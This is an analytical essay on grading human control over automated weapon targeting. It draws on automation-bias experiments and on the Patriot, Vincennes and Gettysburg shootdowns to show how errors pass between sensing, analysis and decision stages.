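Researchers sometimes call a detector "end-to-end" because one network goes from pixels to labeled boxes. A more extreme design goes from pixels to action. Engineers could train a drone's network on recordings of what pilots saw and how they moved the controls. The network would then turn video into steering commands without having to produce a box, a class or a choice of target along the way.

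Suppose such a drone dives at a bus. If it had a conventional pipeline, an engineer could replay the flight, find a box labeled "troop carrier" with a score of 0.8, and conclude that the classification was wrong. With the single network, the software may not distinguish a bus from a troop carrier, which would be a failure of analysis. It may distinguish them, but the recorded pilots attacked any large vehicle and training reproduced their choices. Or the drone may have been steering toward a truck behind the bus and missed. Each fault would need a different repair, but the recorded steering commands might be identical in all three cases.

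Engineers can search the network's internal numbers for signs of what it has recognized, for example by training a second program to predict "bus" or "troop carrier" from them. If the predictions are accurate, the network contains that information, but its steering may not depend on it. Steering may not depend on the labels the crew sees either. A designer could add an output that draws labeled boxes on the crew's screen while a separate branch of the network steers, so the screen could correctly show "bus" while the drone dived at the bus.

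If software keeps learning during use, the version that carries out an attack may differ from the one engineers tested. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that a weapon requires. They therefore object to including learning in the field in the definition of "autonomous", since doing so would settle the debate in advance. Their objection does not apply to a network that engineers retrain between missions and test again before release, though each version needs its own test results.

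### Grading the function from outside

One remedy is to grade only what the software does and what people can still do, ignoring how the software works. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) takes this approach to a weapon that uses machine learning to detect and classify a target and then leaves the decision to an operator. It describes the weapon as having functions with varying degrees of autonomy, rather than as autonomous as such.

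A C for analysis requires that people be able to check the evidence, and learned software can make it harder to tell whether they can. For a detector that works on ordinary video, the picture can serve as the evidence. An analyst who sees a bus can reject the label "troop carrier" without knowing how the network arrived at it. If the network works on raw radar returns that no person can interpret, the analyst has nothing to compare with the label, and analysis should get a D.

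A display that explains the network's output justifies a C, the higher degree of human control, only if operators in a trial could use it to identify wrong labels in the time available. Puscas considers such displays important but warns that they make the operator's work more complex, which can itself weaken human control.

Outside grading also works for the drone with a single network. Testers can put a tank and a bus in front of it, repeat the test with different positions and backgrounds, and record what it attacks. If it regularly picks the tank and nobody can cancel, decision selection gets a D, wherever in the network the choice occurs. But testers cannot learn from this method why the drone sometimes picks the bus, and a drone that picks the bus once in ten flights gets the same letters as one that picks it once in ten thousand.

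### Adding a record of tests

A second remedy is to keep the letters and attach a record of reliability and test conditions to each stage. *Why Domain Matters* (Wille, Miller and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible model from underwater object detection. It defines conditions by measurable properties of the scene, the image and how the camera captured it, and evaluates detectors separately for each condition. On public datasets, this revealed previously hidden failures. For a drone, similar properties would include the light, the vegetation, the height of the camera and the size of the vehicle in pixels.

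The record for the analysis stage could have these entries:

| Entry | What it should contain | Why the letter is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact trained network and its date | An update can change the errors without changing anyone's role |
| Labels | The definition of each class, with difficult examples | Two detectors can use "vehicle" for different sets of objects |
| Threshold | The value, who set it, and who can change it | It contains a judgment about false alarms and misses |
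| Error rates | Hits and false alarms at that threshold, for each condition | The same C or D fits good and bad detectors |
| Prevalence | The share of targets in the test and the share expected in use | It can change the precision from 92 to 49 percent |
| Calibration | How often objects with a given score were targets, and where | The crew may read the score as a probability |
| Untested conditions | Known gaps, such as snow or camouflage | The letter gives no warning when the unit enters one |

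For acquisition, the record would instead include the smallest object that the sensor and the resized image can show. For decision selection, it would include how often the weapon picked the wrong object when several were in view.

This remedy addresses most of the problems with learned software, but it requires many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials on objects that are not targets, with no false alarms. To get the same assurance for every combination of five kinds of light, four kinds of terrain and three distances, they need 60 sets of trials, or 180,000 trials in all. The trials also have to be independent. Frames from one video mostly show the same objects in the same light, so the 3,316 frames from 80 videos that Liezenga and colleagues used provide much less evidence than 3,316 separate scenes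 would.

No armed force is likely to test every combination of conditions, and an enemy may create some that nobody thought to include. A partial record is still useful if it lists its gaps, because a commander can then keep the weapon out of untested conditions or require a person to approve each target there. The record could also mislead, because a precise figure such as "2 percent false alarms" may seem more authoritative than a letter grade, even when the tests took place in a different country and season.

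### Merging stages

The third remedy is to give one grade to stages that nobody can inspect separately. For the drone with a single network, the profile could grade all four stages together with one D and state that no output between the camera and the steering can be inspected. This would be less misleading than four separate Ds, which could suggest that somebody had tested each stage separately.

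Merging stages removes useful detail from the profile, and merging all four reduces it to a single level of autonomy. A manufacturer that did not want to publish its classification errors could also claim that its classifier was inseparable from the rest of the software. Graders should therefore merge two stages only if no output passes between them that a person or a separate program can read and that the later stage uses. An ordinary detector's features and class scores both belong to the analysis stage, and its boxes form a usable boundary between analysis and decision. The drone that draws boxes on a screen but steers by a separate branch has no such boundary, because its steering does not use the boxes.

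The test also affects how much human approval counts toward a grade. Suppose the designers of the single-network drone add a button, and the drone cannot dive until an operator presses it. If the drone's only output is steering, the button does not earn it a B for decision selection, because the operator may not know which of two vehicles ahead it will hit, and so approves a dive instead of a target. To earn the B, the designers would have to make the drone mark one vehicle before the dive and then steer only toward that vehicle. Engineers could then test the marking and the steering separately.

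## What experiments show about automating early and late stages

A stage profile records whether people can stop a wrong attack, but not how often they do. Psychologists have studied similar questions for decades, mostly by having a machine help students and then make a mistake. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's advice to the U.S. Army assumes that people cope better with wrong information than with a wrong recommendation. Experiments with simple tasks mostly support this, but the evidence from realistic work is limited and disputed.

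### How to measure automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can cause errors of commission, in which an officer follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a bus that software has labeled a troop carrier. It can also cause errors of omission, in which the officer overlooks a real troop carrier because the software did not mark it.

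To measure the bias, researchers also need to count the errors people make without help. If officers misidentify 30 percent of a set of blurry vehicles when they work alone, and 50 percent of the same vehicles when software labels them wrongly, the wrong labels account for 20 percentage points. A researcher who tested the officers only with the software might attribute all 50 to the labels.

### Status reports and recommendations

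In 1990 William Crocoll and Bruce Coury ran a simulated air-defense task in which participants identified aircraft with a machine's help. Some received status information, which was the machine's identification of the aircraft, while others received a recommendation about what to do. When the machine was right, participants did better with any kind of help than alone, and no kind was clearly better than the others. When it was wrong, recommendations did more harm than status information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later used the experiment to support their model.

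In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman tried a task closer to targeting. Their 18 participants matched enemy units with friendly units that could attack them. One aid organized the relevant information. Three others automated the decision to different degrees, by ranking all possible attacks, listing the best few or recommending one. The aids were right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

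Correct help made people faster. When the aids were right 80 percent of the time, mistakes by any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than mistakes by the information aid. When the aids were right only 60 percent of the time, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. So the advantage of automating the earlier stage depended on reliability. This may be because people had stopped relying on recommendations from the less reliable aids, but the accuracy figures alone can't establish that.

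Recommendations can reduce the total number of mistakes even if they do more harm when they are wrong. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 identifications with software that is right 95 percent of the time (an invented rate).

| | Information display | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| People are right when the software is right | 90% | 96% |
| People are right when the software is wrong | 70% | 40% |
| Human errors in the 950 cases where the software is right | 95 | 38 |
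| Software errors that people fail to correct, out of 50 | 15 | 30 |
| Total errors | 110 | 68 |

The recommendation prevents 42 errors overall but doubles the number of software errors that go uncorrected. At these rates, it produces fewer total errors whenever the software is right more than about 83 percent of the time. A commander might still prefer the information display if the software's errors are mostly civilian vehicles labeled as military and people's errors are mostly missed targets. Experiments that report only average accuracy do not help with this choice.

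Two other experiments compared stages while the automation was working. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) had 40 novices do an air traffic control task. Each person received automation of one of the four stages, or none, and a computer switched it on and off according to workload. During the automated periods, people did significantly better with automated information acquisition than with automated decision making. The five groups probably had only about eight people each, and the experiment did not test what happened when the automation made mistakes.

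*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control of a simulated weapon task with two automated versions. In the partial version, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot kept control of weapon release. In the full version, everything was automatic. Both versions reduced errors in a tracking task, and people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Making the last decision may have kept them more alert, but the result doesn't establish that they would have refused to fire at a wrong target.

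### The trade-off between routine work and failure

Wickens and others call the trade-off between routine performance and coping with failures the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. They also expect more automation to reduce both people's workload and their situation awareness, and the reduced awareness would explain why people do worse when the automation fails.

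In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize a 2014 meta-analysis in which three of them tested this idea across 18 experiments. For each experiment, the 2014 team ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. A tau of 1 for performance means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it got worse each time.

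| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | Lighter |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Poorer |

The averages support the trade-off, but individual experiments varied widely. Awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, did not change in four, and improved in two. The workload result was also of borderline statistical significance.

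Tau does not measure the size of these effects. The team gave two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. In an experiment with two conditions, a significant fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent therefore gets a tau of −1, the same as a fall from 90 to 40 percent. A navy could not use these figures to estimate how many more wrong attacks a crew would allow if the grade for decisions changed from B to C.

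The most relevant result for stage profiles comes from six experiments that compared automated information with automated decisions. The average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure suggests that danger increases at the step from analysis to decision selection, but it is only a promising lead that needs independent confirmation. The meta-analysis team found the pattern by searching its data afterward, and only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from one research group, which included two of the meta-analysis's authors.

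"Breakdown" in these figures means the automation stopped completely and people had to take over. Operators have an obvious reason to take over when a computer shuts down, but they may have none when it labels a bus as a troop carrier. The meta-analysis included errors from following wrong advice under situation awareness, if it counted them at all. It used Crocoll and Coury's experiment only as evidence about routine performance, although the experiment's most important finding for weapons is about wrong advice.

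None of the 18 experiments compared a system with highly automated information and moderately automated decisions to one with less automated information and more automated decisions, which is the comparison that the 2000 model's design advice depends on. The meta-analysis could not have ranked the two designs anyway, for the same reason that the profiles D-A-A-A and B-B-B-B cannot be ranked. Systems that automate a decision usually automate the earlier stages too, so some of the harm could come from the total amount of automation rather than from automating the decision in particular.

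### Do professionals respond differently?

All but four of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning extracted the other four and found little sign of the trade-off.

| Participants and task | Tau for routine performance | Tau after a breakdown | Tau for awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, outside their own specialty | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty personnel scheduling several drones in a futuristic scenario | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
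| Air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full flight simulator | 1 | Not measured | Not measured |

The only result for breakdowns came from the air traffic controllers, and it showed no significant effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the trade-off may apply to tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that designers should not assume it applies to complex work.

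The table understates the evidence from the airline pilots. In that experiment, published in 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots either a status display, which showed where ice was forming on the aircraft, or a command display, which told them how to respond. Accurate displays improved the pilots' performance, but inaccurate ones made it worse than having no display, especially when they gave commands. Sarter and Schroeder found the same contrast as Crocoll and Coury, but with professional pilots. The table's breakdown column omits this result because the displays kept working but gave wrong information.

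Another experiment with professionals found harm from mistakes at an earlier stage. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, gave controllers a program that detected aircraft on conflicting paths. The controllers found conflicts sooner and more accurately with reliable automation than alone, but did significantly worse when it was imperfect. Detecting a conflict is information analysis, and the harm occurred even though experienced controllers still made the decisions.

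Jamieson and Skraaning base their case mainly on evidence from nuclear power plant simulators. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reanalyzes a 2002 experiment in which licensed crews carried out test procedures in a full plant simulation. The crews followed the procedures manually and with three degrees of computer automation, and in some tests a valve failed to close. More automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or their response to failures. It improved their measured situation awareness, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a decline.

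Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect properly, because the valve had failed but the computer helping the crews had not. Working fault-management software should help people manage a stuck valve. The equivalent in a missile-defense battery would be to break a launcher and leave the target-identification software intact. That would be a useful exercise, but it would not show whether the crew notices a wrong identification.

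They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The equivalent mistake in a battery would be to conclude that a crew knew the altitude of a particular aircraft because a test showed they knew that altitude helps to distinguish airliners from missiles.

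The operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties also favored Wickens by supporting the lumberjack model, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge in their slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Ratings are weaker evidence than performance, since people can feel out of touch and still do the job well. But performance may also have been too hard to measure with only eight crews in each condition. If automation lowered performance by an average of half a standard deviation of the differences between conditions, an ordinary comparison of two conditions with eight crews would detect the harm only about 23 percent of the time.

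In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their skeptical conclusion. The debate then turned to what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that very narrow and very broad definitions both make it hard to explain people's performance, and it uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. The same problem arises with weapons. If a radar sends poor data to a classifier that is working normally, the crew gets a wrong label, but it is unclear whether the automation has failed.

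Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe three more studies from plant simulators. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The slides describe most participants as engineers rather than licensed operators, but a summary table lists them as licensed operators. The reported statistics suggest that only about six people took part, so the lack of an effect after a failure is hard to interpret.

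In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped the automation handle system failures. Researchers used measures of performance and awareness, video and interviews to look for moments when the operators had lost track of what the plant was doing. They identified 17 probable cases, which plant experts then examined. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm to performance did not occur. Because the study was exploratory and varied displays and staffing as well as automation, it is weak evidence about the effect of automation alone.

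In the third study, experts had classified six plant scenarios as having high or low automation, and researchers tried to reproduce the classifications by counting automatic devices and measuring how long they were active. They could get almost any classification by changing the formula. The stage grades used here depend instead on what people can see and stop, which may be easier to observe. But graders would still have to agree on the grades before an experiment could show how a grade affects a crew.

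In 2020 Monica Tatasciore and colleagues had undergraduates track other vessels in a simulated submarine control room. One aid supported information acquisition and analysis, and the other recommended decisions. Late in the task, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. The decision aid improved routine performance and reduced workload more than the information aid did. Participants still coped when the decision aid disappeared or was wrong, so being a student does not fully explain who copes when automation fails. The information aid reduced participants' awareness compared with having no aid. These results count against a simple rule that automating early stages is safe and automating late stages is dangerous.

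### Cues that draw attention away

In the submarine experiment, automating information had a drawback even though people still made the decisions. Older research suggests one way this can happen. In 1999 Michelle Yeh, Wickens and Jacob Seagull had people search for targets in simulated terrain while a display marked where some of the targets were. The markings helped people find the targets they expected but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones.

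In the earlier example, drone software draws boxes around three missile launchers and misses a fourth. The operator might also overlook an ambulance that the software didn't box. This could be more serious than missing the fourth launcher if an officer approves a strike on a marked launcher near the ambulance. An experiment that scored only whether the operator found the marked launchers would record a benefit from the software.

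Lowering the detection threshold, so that the software marks more objects, also changes how people respond. Experiments on warning systems have generally found that frequent false alarms make people slower or less likely to respond. Frequent misses make people spend more time checking the raw data, which leaves them less attention for other tasks. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm overall. The air traffic controllers in Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment tended to do worse with a program that missed conflicts, but the difference was marginal.

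So a threshold that suits an analyst with one video feed, who can compensate for missed objects by watching the whole picture, may be wrong for an analyst with six, who has to rely on the boxes to decide where to look.

### People reviewing AI identifications

Experiments with an explicit AI adviser have begun to test something close to a targeting review. In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images and asked them to distinguish enemies from civilians and decide whether to use lethal force. Participants made a first choice, heard a robot's opinion and then made a final choice. The robot disagreed at random. When it did, people reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

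This design measures influence well because each participant's first choice can be compared with their final one. It probably exaggerates how easily a trained analyst would change their mind, since the images disappeared before anyone could check them again. Analysts who can replay a video don't have to rely on memory, though those who see only a brief clip before approving a strike may have to.

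In another experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those with the most. Whether the adviser was described as highly competent or still under test also affected how much participants relied on the advice. An armed force could therefore change how much its analysts rely on a program by changing what it tells them about the program in training.

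Few of the participants in either experiment did such work for a living, and the advice came from a script rather than a fielded targeting system. Both experiments are still useful because they separate a person's own judgment from the effect of the advice. Many real displays mix the two by showing the label and the picture together.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that this arrangement often automates human analysis that its designers meant only to support. They say the person becomes a passive supervisor and may reflect and learn less. This claim is an argument rather than an experimental result, but researchers could test it by having half the analysts record their own label before seeing the software's. If those analysts caught more wrong labels, a military force would have to decide whether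 the improvement was worth the extra time.

Explanations and confidence scores need the same kind of test, with both correct and wrong labels. For example, a program might highlight the wheels and hull that led it to label a vehicle a troop carrier. The highlighting might help an analyst notice that the wheels belong to a bus, or it might make the wrong label more convincing. If 95 percent of the labels in an experiment were correct, an explanation that persuaded everyone to agree could raise average accuracy while making every software error harder to catch.

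A confidence score can help people decide which labels to check if it is calibrated for the setting where they use it. Participants in a laboratory with accurate scores would learn to trust labels scored 0.9. Analysts who kept that habit in an area with fewer targets would check too few labels, because labels scored 0.9 would be wrong more often there.

Time limits affect both remedies. An officer who has two minutes to review 12 recommendations has ten seconds for each. If reading an explanation takes four seconds, six remain for looking at the picture. A trial without a time limit could therefore show a benefit that disappears in use, so a trial with a fixed time for each target would be more informative.

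### From the laboratory to a military unit

Experiments usually contain far more machine errors than an armed force would tolerate. If software mislabels one item in 500, a participant who reviews 100 labels has an 82 percent chance of seeing no errors, and researchers would need about 25,000 reviews to observe 50 errors. They raise the error rate to keep the experiment short, but analysts who have not seen a mistake for a month may be less careful than participants who see one every few minutes. The results from Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman are consistent with this concern, because the difference between information and decision aids appeared when the aids were more reliable.

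In some experiments, the machine also makes errors at random, including on pictures that people find easy. Trained detectors tend to fail on small, distant or camouflaged vehicles, which are often hard for people too. Suppose analysts catch 90 percent of wrong labels on clear pictures and 40 percent on blurry ones. They will catch 65 percent of the errors in an experiment that splits them evenly between the two kinds, but only 45 percent in the field if nine-tenths of the errors there are on blurry pictures.

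Military training and teamwork could improve on these figures. A second analyst might catch an error that the first missed, and a crew that practices with faulty software may learn where to look. However, an analyst who sees that a colleague has approved a label might check it less carefully. Fear, fatigue and pressure from commanders are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and it isn't obvious whether they would make people check more or less.

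Armed forces could measure much of this themselves by planting wrong labels in realistic exercises and counting how many their crews correct. If crews corrected 90 percent of wrong labels with one display and 70 percent with another, a navy would need about 60 independent planted errors per display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same few crews each saw many of the errors, because one unusually careful crew could affect many of the results.

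## How an error at one stage reaches the next

The stages of an attack mostly work in series, so each one starts from what the previous one produced. If each of four stages independently goes wrong 5 percent of the time and nobody corrects anything, 18.5 percent of attacks will contain at least one error. The four letters in a stage profile can look like four independent safeguards instead. If four such safeguards each missed 5 percent of wrong attacks, only about six in a million would get past them all. Where a real weapon falls between these extremes depends on how often people at a later stage notice a mistake from an earlier one.

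### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose software identifies 1,000 objects as targets and is wrong about 5 percent of them, or 50. An officer has to approve each attack and can watch the video behind each label. If the officer catches 60 percent of the errors, 20 remain, which is 2 percent of all the identifications. The unit then gets a new display that shows only the label and the location. If the officer now catches 20 percent of the errors, 40 remain, or 4 percent. (All these rates are invented.)

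Twice as many wrong attacks go ahead, but decision selection gets a B both times because the officer must still approve each attack. The analysis grade changes from C to D because the officer can no longer check the evidence. Someone who reads the whole profile would therefore see a warning that someone who asks only whether a human approves each attack would miss. If the video is still available but the officer stops opening it, none of the grades change.

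A second reviewer helps less than it seems to. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are obvious and 25 are on blurry pictures, and the first officer catches all of the obvious ones but only five of the others. That is still 60 percent overall, but the 20 remaining errors are all hard ones. A second officer with the same skill and the same pictures would catch about four of those, leaving 16. If the two officers' mistakes had been independent, only eight would remain. A second reviewer with a different source of information, such as a list of friendly vehicles in the area, could catch errors that neither officer can see in the pictures.

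### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. According to American Forces Press Service (2004), U.S. Central Command gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to a failed transponder on the Tornado, and found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

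The trouble started in information acquisition. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queried the Tornado by radio, but the aircraft's transponder did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it did not have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew talked to headquarters through another battery and knew less about the surrounding air traffic.

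In the analysis stage, the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met those criteria as the aircraft began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the missiles Iraq had.

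The crew then had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to recognize false alarms. An obvious way to check the label was the IFF query, which brought no reply, but the computer had also used the missing reply as a criterion for the label. A single broken transponder therefore contributed to the wrong label and made it look right to anyone who checked it.

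A missing reply was also weak evidence of a missile, because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. If one friendly flight in 1,000 had a failed transponder (an invented rate), 41 friendly flights and nine missiles would not have replied. The board found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, so the true rate may have been higher. It also noted that 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could lead to a shootdown.

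With the transponder silent, the Tornado's safety depended mostly on the flight-path criteria and on information that never reached the battery. The crew's decision added little protection, because their screen showed a missile and they had few other sources of information. The accounts do not fully settle how automated that decision was. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided and launched, while the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". This difference would change the grade for decision selection in the earlier profile of Patriot between a B and a C. In either case, a crew that believed the label would probably have let the Patriot missile launch.

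Commanders responded by trying to add a human step. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), an account by an army psychologist who had studied the system since the 1970s, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until somebody returned it to ready, which was supposed to give people a second look.

The second look failed when electromagnetic interference made a radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, its seeker switched on, found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and homed in on it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

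Under the definition used here, the officer who ordered the launchers made ready activated the system, apparently without realizing it. That order was a human step between the false track and the launch, but it could not serve as a review because the officer did not know what it would do. The interceptor's seeker then introduced a new error by homing on an object that nobody had considered attacking.

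Investigators disagreed about where the fault lay. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation had attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley thinks the crews did what the army had trained them to do, and that the army had trusted the system naively. He is not a neutral witness, since he had warned against the automatic mode in 1992 and the army had ignored him. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that the displays, software and protocols were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq, and recommended changing all of them to give operators more control.

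### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's equipment had recorded the airliner fairly accurately. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his findings with what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public. The last row comes from Snopes, which compares what the ship's consoles showed with what the crew remembered.

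| | First account | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Transponder signal | Mode II, which military aircraft use | Mode III only, which military and civilian aircraft both use |

Crowe was not on the ship, so his account is an imperfect guide to what the crew believed. But Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, based on leaks from the investigation, describes the same kind of mistake. Pentagon sources told the magazine that sailors had misread the radar data under the pressure of combat and passed faulty information to the captain, Will Rogers, who then ordered two missiles launched.

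From these accounts, the ship would get roughly a B for analysis, because the equipment supplied the aircraft's height and speed and people judged what it was. Decision selection would get an A or a B, because the captain chose to fire. Like the earlier grades, these are constructions. The Patriot crew accepted a computer's wrong conclusion, whereas the Vincennes crew drew a wrong conclusion from data that were mostly right. A rule requiring a person to identify every target would not have saved Flight 655, because people made the identification and got it wrong.

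The captain's decision depended on what sailors told him about their screens. If a display shows only the current height, someone has to remember an earlier figure to know whether an aircraft is climbing, and then report this correctly while other people are talking. The Navy seems to have thought the equipment contributed. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the devices that display critical information about approaching targets. So the weak point was the passage of information from the consoles to the captain, which falls between the stages that a profile grades.

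This crew also misread silence. Snopes reports that they called the aircraft four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one, and took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner would have been most likely to respond. Seven unanswered calls are strong evidence of hostility only if a harmless aircraft would probably have answered one of them. If its pilots were listening to air traffic control instead, the later calls added almost no evidence beyond the first.

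### More candidates than people can review

The captain of the Vincennes had to assess one aircraft. Software that analyzes data quickly can give people far more possible targets, which affects how well they review each one. Suppose two officers divide the possible targets between them and spend five minutes on each. Together they can review 24 an hour, which is as many as their old software produces. New software with the same error rate produces 120 an hour, which leaves one minute for each. Assume the officers catch 60 percent of the errors when they have five minutes per target but only 20 percent when they have one.

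| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per hour | 24 | 120 |
| Time for each | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Wrong identifications per hour, at 5% | 1.2 | 6 |
| Wrong approvals per hour | 0.48 | 4.8 |

The software produces five times as many candidates, and ten times as many errors get through. The officers still approve every target, so the grade for decision selection stays at B. An engineer who tested only the software would find nothing wrong with the new version, because its error rate is the same as before.

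The unit could keep the five-minute review and let the other 96 candidates lapse. At B, it would miss targets as a result, but at C, where silence counts as consent, all 96 would be attacked without anyone having examined them. Moving from B to C is therefore riskier for a unit that expects to be overloaded than for one with time to spare.

Public evidence about review capacity comes mainly from air defense. FlightGlobal reports that the crew that shot down the Tornado was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. They did not have to decide whether to fire on every track, but the others competed for their attention in the minute they had. Quiet periods can be just as harmful. Hawley quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew with plenty of time on average may still have too little when it has to decide, partly because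 people watch less carefully when nothing happens for hours.

Late approval is also a weak check because most of the choices have already been made. An officer who receives a finished recommendation can accept or reject it, but has little chance to ask for data from another sensor or find out what the software left out. Bode and Watts conclude that the speed of air-defense systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on their operators can leave them unable to deliberate at all.

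Moving approval to a higher headquarters does not create more time. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Every launch needed specific permission, and Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this to be practical. In his view, the change effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm this would have done. He accepts a high degree of automation against large missile attacks, where operators who insist on checking everything could let some missiles through.

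A better remedy is to do more of the review before the rush, or to send people fewer candidates. Planners can set safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended. A unit can also limit how many candidates its software forwards per hour, though the ranking then has more influence over which ones people see.

### When an abort can still stop an error

An abort after launch can correct an earlier mistake if new information arrives, someone understands it, and the order reaches the missile in time. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, an abort will stop only one wrong attack in eight.

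New information is often the condition least likely to be met. If the person who can abort sees the same wrong label that led to the launch, they have no reason to abort. In the Tornado case, the Ministry of Defence believes that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. Waiting before launch is safer than relying on an abort afterward, but if the target is a real missile, waiting gives it more time to arrive.

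The Army's board of inquiry into the F/A-18 shootdown found that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the engagement, and it recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit. If he is right, the ability to abort gave the pilot almost no protection.

A more recent case shows that an engagement can continue even when warnings do arrive. Late on 21 December 2024 (universal time), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed an aircraft, whose crew ejected in time. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks at 11:25 p.m.,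 the minute the shooting began, and that a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The watch captain still gave no order to cancel the engagement or cease fire for almost five minutes.

The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the pilot, who sped up and saw the missile's motor burn out. Nothing in that account suggests that an abort saved the aircraft. The second aircraft's crew had seen the first explosion before the second missile launched, so an immediate order to hold fire might have spared them the attack, even without an abort.

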